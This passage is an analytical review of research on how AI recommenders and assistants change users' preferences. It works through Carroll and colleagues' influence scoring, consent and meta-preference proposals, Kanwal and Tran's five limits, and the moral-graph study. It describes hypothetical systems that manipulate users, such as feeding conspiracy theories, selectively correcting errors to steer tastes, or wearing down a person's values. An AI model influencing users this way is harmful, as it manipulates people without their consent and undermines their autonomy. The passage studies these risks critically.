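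The initial Bob seems like the best judge only because he starts out sensible. If he starts out believing conspiracy theories, the system will keep supplying them and try to revive his interest if he loses it. Scoring by the initial self can also push people away from the values they started with. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's in which Derek longs to be a poet but would come to hate the life. A system that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he became.

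Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem. If it plans far enough ahead, it can make up for any reward it loses while changing someone, because that person will be easier to please afterwards. But a system that plans only a very short way ahead may choose clickbait, which gets a click but loses the reader's trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring influence. Besides the three in the table, a designer could score influence by the states of mind a person would have had without the system, forbid the system to alter how her states of mind develop, let it look only one step ahead, or choose one state of mind as correct. Each of these seven can leave a person worse off, by at least one of her own reward functions, than if the system did nothing.

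Their own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids this by allowing the system to follow only a course of action that is at least as good as inaction by the standards of every state of mind. Among these courses, it must pick one that no alternative improves on by the standards of one state of mind without being worse by those of another. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. The rule also counts states of mind that the system could produce but never does. If the meal program could turn the meat-eater into someone passionate about burgers, the bean recipes could be ruled out because she would then rate them below inaction, even if the program never changed her in that way. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule will often recommend doing nothing.

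Now suppose that Bob is a child and the AI offers him violin lessons instead of conspiracy theories. He hates the lessons at first and later loves them. The same numbers describe this case, but many people would now favour the influence. Carroll and colleagues vary the story in similar ways to argue that the formal structure may not be enough to determine which influence is good.

Bob supplies the scores, but the designer decides which version of him to take them from. The model has no direct way to represent Bob's own view on that choice, because a reward function rates actions, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future models could include ratings of such changes, which would be revision criteria.

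### Changes a user would welcome

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that designers can't prevent manipulation without knowing what preferences users want to have. Several researchers had tried to prevent it by tracing what causes a user's preferences to change. One method penalised a recommender for moving users away from the preferences they would have developed if it had shown them items at random. Ashton and Franklin object that some users like the way a recommender changes them.

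The meat-eater and her brother might watch the same cooking videos and both lose some of their taste for lamb. She is delighted by the change, but he resents it. The causal records of the two changes could be identical, so the recommender needs information about what each of them thinks of the change to tell the welcome one from the unwelcome one.

This argument shows that higher-order preferences are necessary for that distinction, but an unwelcome change need not be manipulation. The brother might not want to care about animals, but start caring after he reads an accurate report about a slaughterhouse. The report would have changed him against his wishes without deceiving or pressuring him. Ashton and Franklin partly allow for such cases by also considering people's preferences about *how* their preferences change. They describe manipulation as a change that an outside party makes deliberately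 and without the person's permission, and think it can happen even when the person knows about it.

One proposal is that a recommender ask for consent. Before a month of bean recipes, a meal program could tell a meat-eater that she will probably like lamb less afterwards and ask if she minds. This requires a forecast, which may be hard to make. Film classification is a cruder version that warns viewers what a film contains without predicting how it will affect them. A recommender could also tell users what it has inferred about them. Someone who has watched several musicals from the 1970s could reply that this was a passing whim, and the system could then treat those viewings as an anomaly.

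Of the proposals for limiting influence, this one uses the user's own criterion most directly. Ashton and Franklin themselves point out that a recommender could get around it by first changing someone's higher-order preferences and then changing her tastes with her full consent. They consider higher-order preferences more stable than ordinary ones, since a nearby burger bar may change what a person wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. Yet they accept that a serious illness can change both. Asking the meat-eater for her criterion before she uses the program would make tampering easier to detect, but if the program held her to that answer for twenty years, it would repeat the problem with the initial Bob.

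*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) sorted survey answers by topic and found that 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users. Many of them wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias but disagreed about its direction. The other 82% may not have minded such influence, or may not have thought of it. People also made exceptions, such as wanting an AI never to sound human "unless otherwise asked", so a general rule against influence probably wouldn't match what each of them wants.

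### Five limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran build on Carroll and colleagues' model but assume that influence is unavoidable and often harmless. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. The meat-eater might crave lamb, aim to learn to cook beans, think of herself as a vegetarian and value kindness. In their model, these layers change together with her beliefs and the world around her. The changes depend on what the AI does and on how its designers arrange the interaction, for example, which dish appears at the top of the screen.

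The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, while staying within five limits:

- *Inner coherence*: the total conflict between the layers of her preferences must stay below a set level.
- *Reflective endorsement*: when she looks back at the end of the period, her dissatisfaction with what happened must stay below a set level.
- *Bounded influence*: her preferences must not move too far from where they would have gone under a chosen comparison, such as no intervention or a human tutor.
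- *Epistemic integrity*: the AI must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should preserve her ability to shape her own future.

Kanwal and Tran give formulas for all of these except empowerment. For epistemic integrity, let *b*ⱼ(*t*) be one of her beliefs at time *t*, err the size of its error and 𝔼 the expected value. The rule is

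𝔼[err(*b*ⱼ(*t* + 1))] ≤ err(*b*ⱼ(*t*)), for every belief *b*ⱼ that shapes her preferences.

Suppose the meat-eater thinks it 70% likely that the lambs on the menu lived outdoors, when in fact they didn't. We can measure her error by squaring that probability, which gives 0.49. An advertisement that raised it to 90% would increase the error to 0.81, so the rule forbids it. An inspection report that lowered it to 20% would reduce the error to 0.04. A confusing video with an even chance of either effect would give her an expected error of 0.425, which is still below 0.49, so the rule allows the video even though it misleads her half the time.

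Unlike Bob's scores, this rule can separate conspiracy theories from violin lessons, because conspiracy theories usually give people false beliefs and violin lessons don't. It is less useful when someone chooses which truths to tell. If the meal program corrected every mistake that made lamb look good and none that made beans look good, it could steer the meat-eater without ever increasing an error. The rule also doesn't cover moral disagreement, which Kanwal and Tran deliberately exclude. The woman who objects to killing lambs and the farmer she may become could both have all their facts right and still disagree.

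The limit on influence works poorly for changes that people want. Suppose the meat-eater's liking for lamb would otherwise stay at 7 out of 10, but with the program's help it falls by a point a month to 4 and stays there, as she hoped. The formula adds up each month's gap between the two ratings, 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 and so on, which makes 33 after a year and 69 after two. Any lasting change will eventually exceed any fixed limit, while a relapse would keep the total down. Kanwal and Tran add a second limit, meant to control the speed of change, but as written it restricts the size of each month's gap, however slowly the gap opened.

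The formula also compares averages, so a program with an even chance of raising her liking to 10 or lowering it to 4 would leave the average at 7 and count as having no influence. Measuring the gap in each possible future before averaging could fix this.

Inner coherence and reflective endorsement can both allow a change that goes against a person's values. The meat-eater's craving for lamb conflicts with her objection to killing, and a program could end the conflict by wearing down the objection. If she was glad of this afterwards, the change would satisfy both rules. Bounded influence might still prevent it, but only if the designer set the limit low enough, and a limit that low might also prevent the change she wants.

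Kanwal and Tran call the five limits "meta-preferences", a term they take from Franklin and colleagues, but the limits are the designer's standards for the system rather than the user's own preferences. They acknowledge that the five are normative choices and only one possible set. The user's own criterion would matter more if she could adjust the limits, perhaps by exempting her taste for lamb from the limit on influence. Kanwal and Tran call the formal part of their proposal a sketch and report no experiment. They leave to later research how to measure conflict between the layers, which comparison to use and how high to set each limit.

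### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton had already questioned in 2024 whether AI should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what matters. A utility function also assumes that a person can weigh everything on one scale, but some of her values may not be comparable. The standard theory of rational choice requires her preferences to be consistent but gives no way to judge which ones are acceptable. And when her preferences change or vary with context, "do what she prefers" is no longer a clear instruction.

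"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards. A narrow tool would follow the standards for its task, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Different systems could then serve people with different values without anyone having to combine all of humanity's preferences into one goal.

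The meal program might follow the example of a good dietitian. She doesn't lie about food or take money from a lamb producer to recommend lamb. If a client wants to lose a taste for some food, she helps, and if the client seems to be changing her mind, she asks. She can do all this without knowing whether the meat-eater at thirty or the farmer at fifty is right about killing animals. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves.

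A standard for dietitians may only move the difficulty, though, because "respect the client's wishes" doesn't specify which wishes to respect when the client asks for lamb after telling the dietitian never to let her have it. A good dietitian might use judgement, but an AI system's designer has to build that judgement into the program or hope that training produces it.

The criterion is also no longer the user's alone, since farmers, animal welfare groups and the company selling the program might all have a say. If they agreed that meal programs must never try to change anyone's tastes, the meat-eater couldn't get the help she wants. A standard that allowed such help with the user's consent would give her criterion more influence, but the other parties would have to agree to that standard.

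### Asking people which changes are wise

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed a way to collect shared standards, including people's views about changes of value. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one was from the parent of a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework, and one was about the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

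A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed each person about what an AI should consider when it answers. If someone gave a slogan, the chatbot asked what they pay attention to when making such a choice, or asked for a story from their own life. It summarised the result on a "values card", and 97% of participants reached this stage. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes people who at first wanted the AI to tell the girl not to have an abortion because of the Bible. On reflection, they cared about things like whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience.

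Next, participants compared values. Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with other things that matter. GPT-4 wrote stories in which an imaginary person moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser (yes, no or not sure).

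When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a *moral graph*, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. If people think A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, some of A's support passes to D. As more people took part, one value from a woman who had considered an abortion rose to the top of this ranking but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is only one example, but it suggests how a group might recognise relevant experience without choosing experts in advance.

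About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. The graph contained only one small cycle. The researchers left out conflicts they couldn't resolve, which they say happened about 4% of the time.

The study is useful evidence that people can judge some changes of value as better than others and often agree, but weaker evidence about which changes are wise. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the model could bias their method. People in the Swedish experiments defended political opinions they had never held, so participants in this study might also accept a change because a story gives a good reason for it. There may be few cycles partly because GPT-4 was consistent in choosing which stories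 to tell. A good test would be to write stories for each change and its reverse, and see whether people approve of only one.

Approving of a change in a story is also different from changing that way oneself. The moral graph is evidence about whether people have criteria for change, but little evidence about whether those criteria govern how their own values change.

Suppose researchers made a moral graph about eating meat, and most participants thought that someone who moved from "don't kill animals" to "give animals a good life" had become wiser. An AI that followed the graph would then treat the meat-eater's later change of mind on the farm as progress, though at thirty she would call it a lapse. Participants make these judgements using the designers' definition of "wiser", which draws on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. Her own criterion would have no more weight than anyone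 else's. If participants disagreed too much for the graph to include an arrow between the two values, it would offer no recommendation on the choice that troubles her most.

### Deciding what counts as a value

Zhi-Xuan and all three researchers behind the moral graph contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment*, which makes the graph part of a larger programme. Edelman and colleagues argue that it isn't enough for an AI to do what its operator intends, because the operator may belong to an institution with bad incentives. A company can reduce a user's wish for meaningful connection to a count of daily users, which its investors then reduce to quarterly revenue. The programme's goal is to jointly align AI systems and institutions with what people value.

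One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which set conditions on what can count as a value, much as a grammar sets conditions on sentences without determining what anyone says. A model might require that a value be part of living well rather than just a means to something else, or that it arise from real moral situations. It could also require that a new value improve on an old one, for example by accounting for something the old one missed. Someone torn between honesty and tact might adopt respect for the other person as a broader value that explains when each should come first.

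Edelman and colleagues doubt that adding higher-order preferences to a ranking can settle which preferences deserve authority. A ranking doesn't record why someone holds a preference, so a designer still needs an outside standard to decide. This resembles Watson's complaint that second-order volitions are "simply desires". But thick models need an outside standard too, and at an earlier stage, because the designer must separate values from tastes, fads and addictions before users can fill in their own values. The meat-eater's liking for lamb would probably not qualify as a value, while her wish to share a meal with her family at Easter probably would. Armstrong would have kept the liking and given it a weight.

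Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Kanwal and Tran similarly criticise the programme for describing what coherence between AI and institutions should look like without giving mechanisms to produce it.

One application would be an AI assistant that helps people work out what they value. If a user asked for help with healthy living, it might find out whether she cares about having energy and enjoying exercise or about improving her test results. The meal program could ask the meat-eater whether she objects to the killing itself or to the way the animals live. Edelman and colleagues list distinguishing real help of this kind from subtle manipulation as an open problem. The meal program's question might help the meat-eater express a view she already holds, or it might introduce the distinction that later persuades her to eat lamb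 again.
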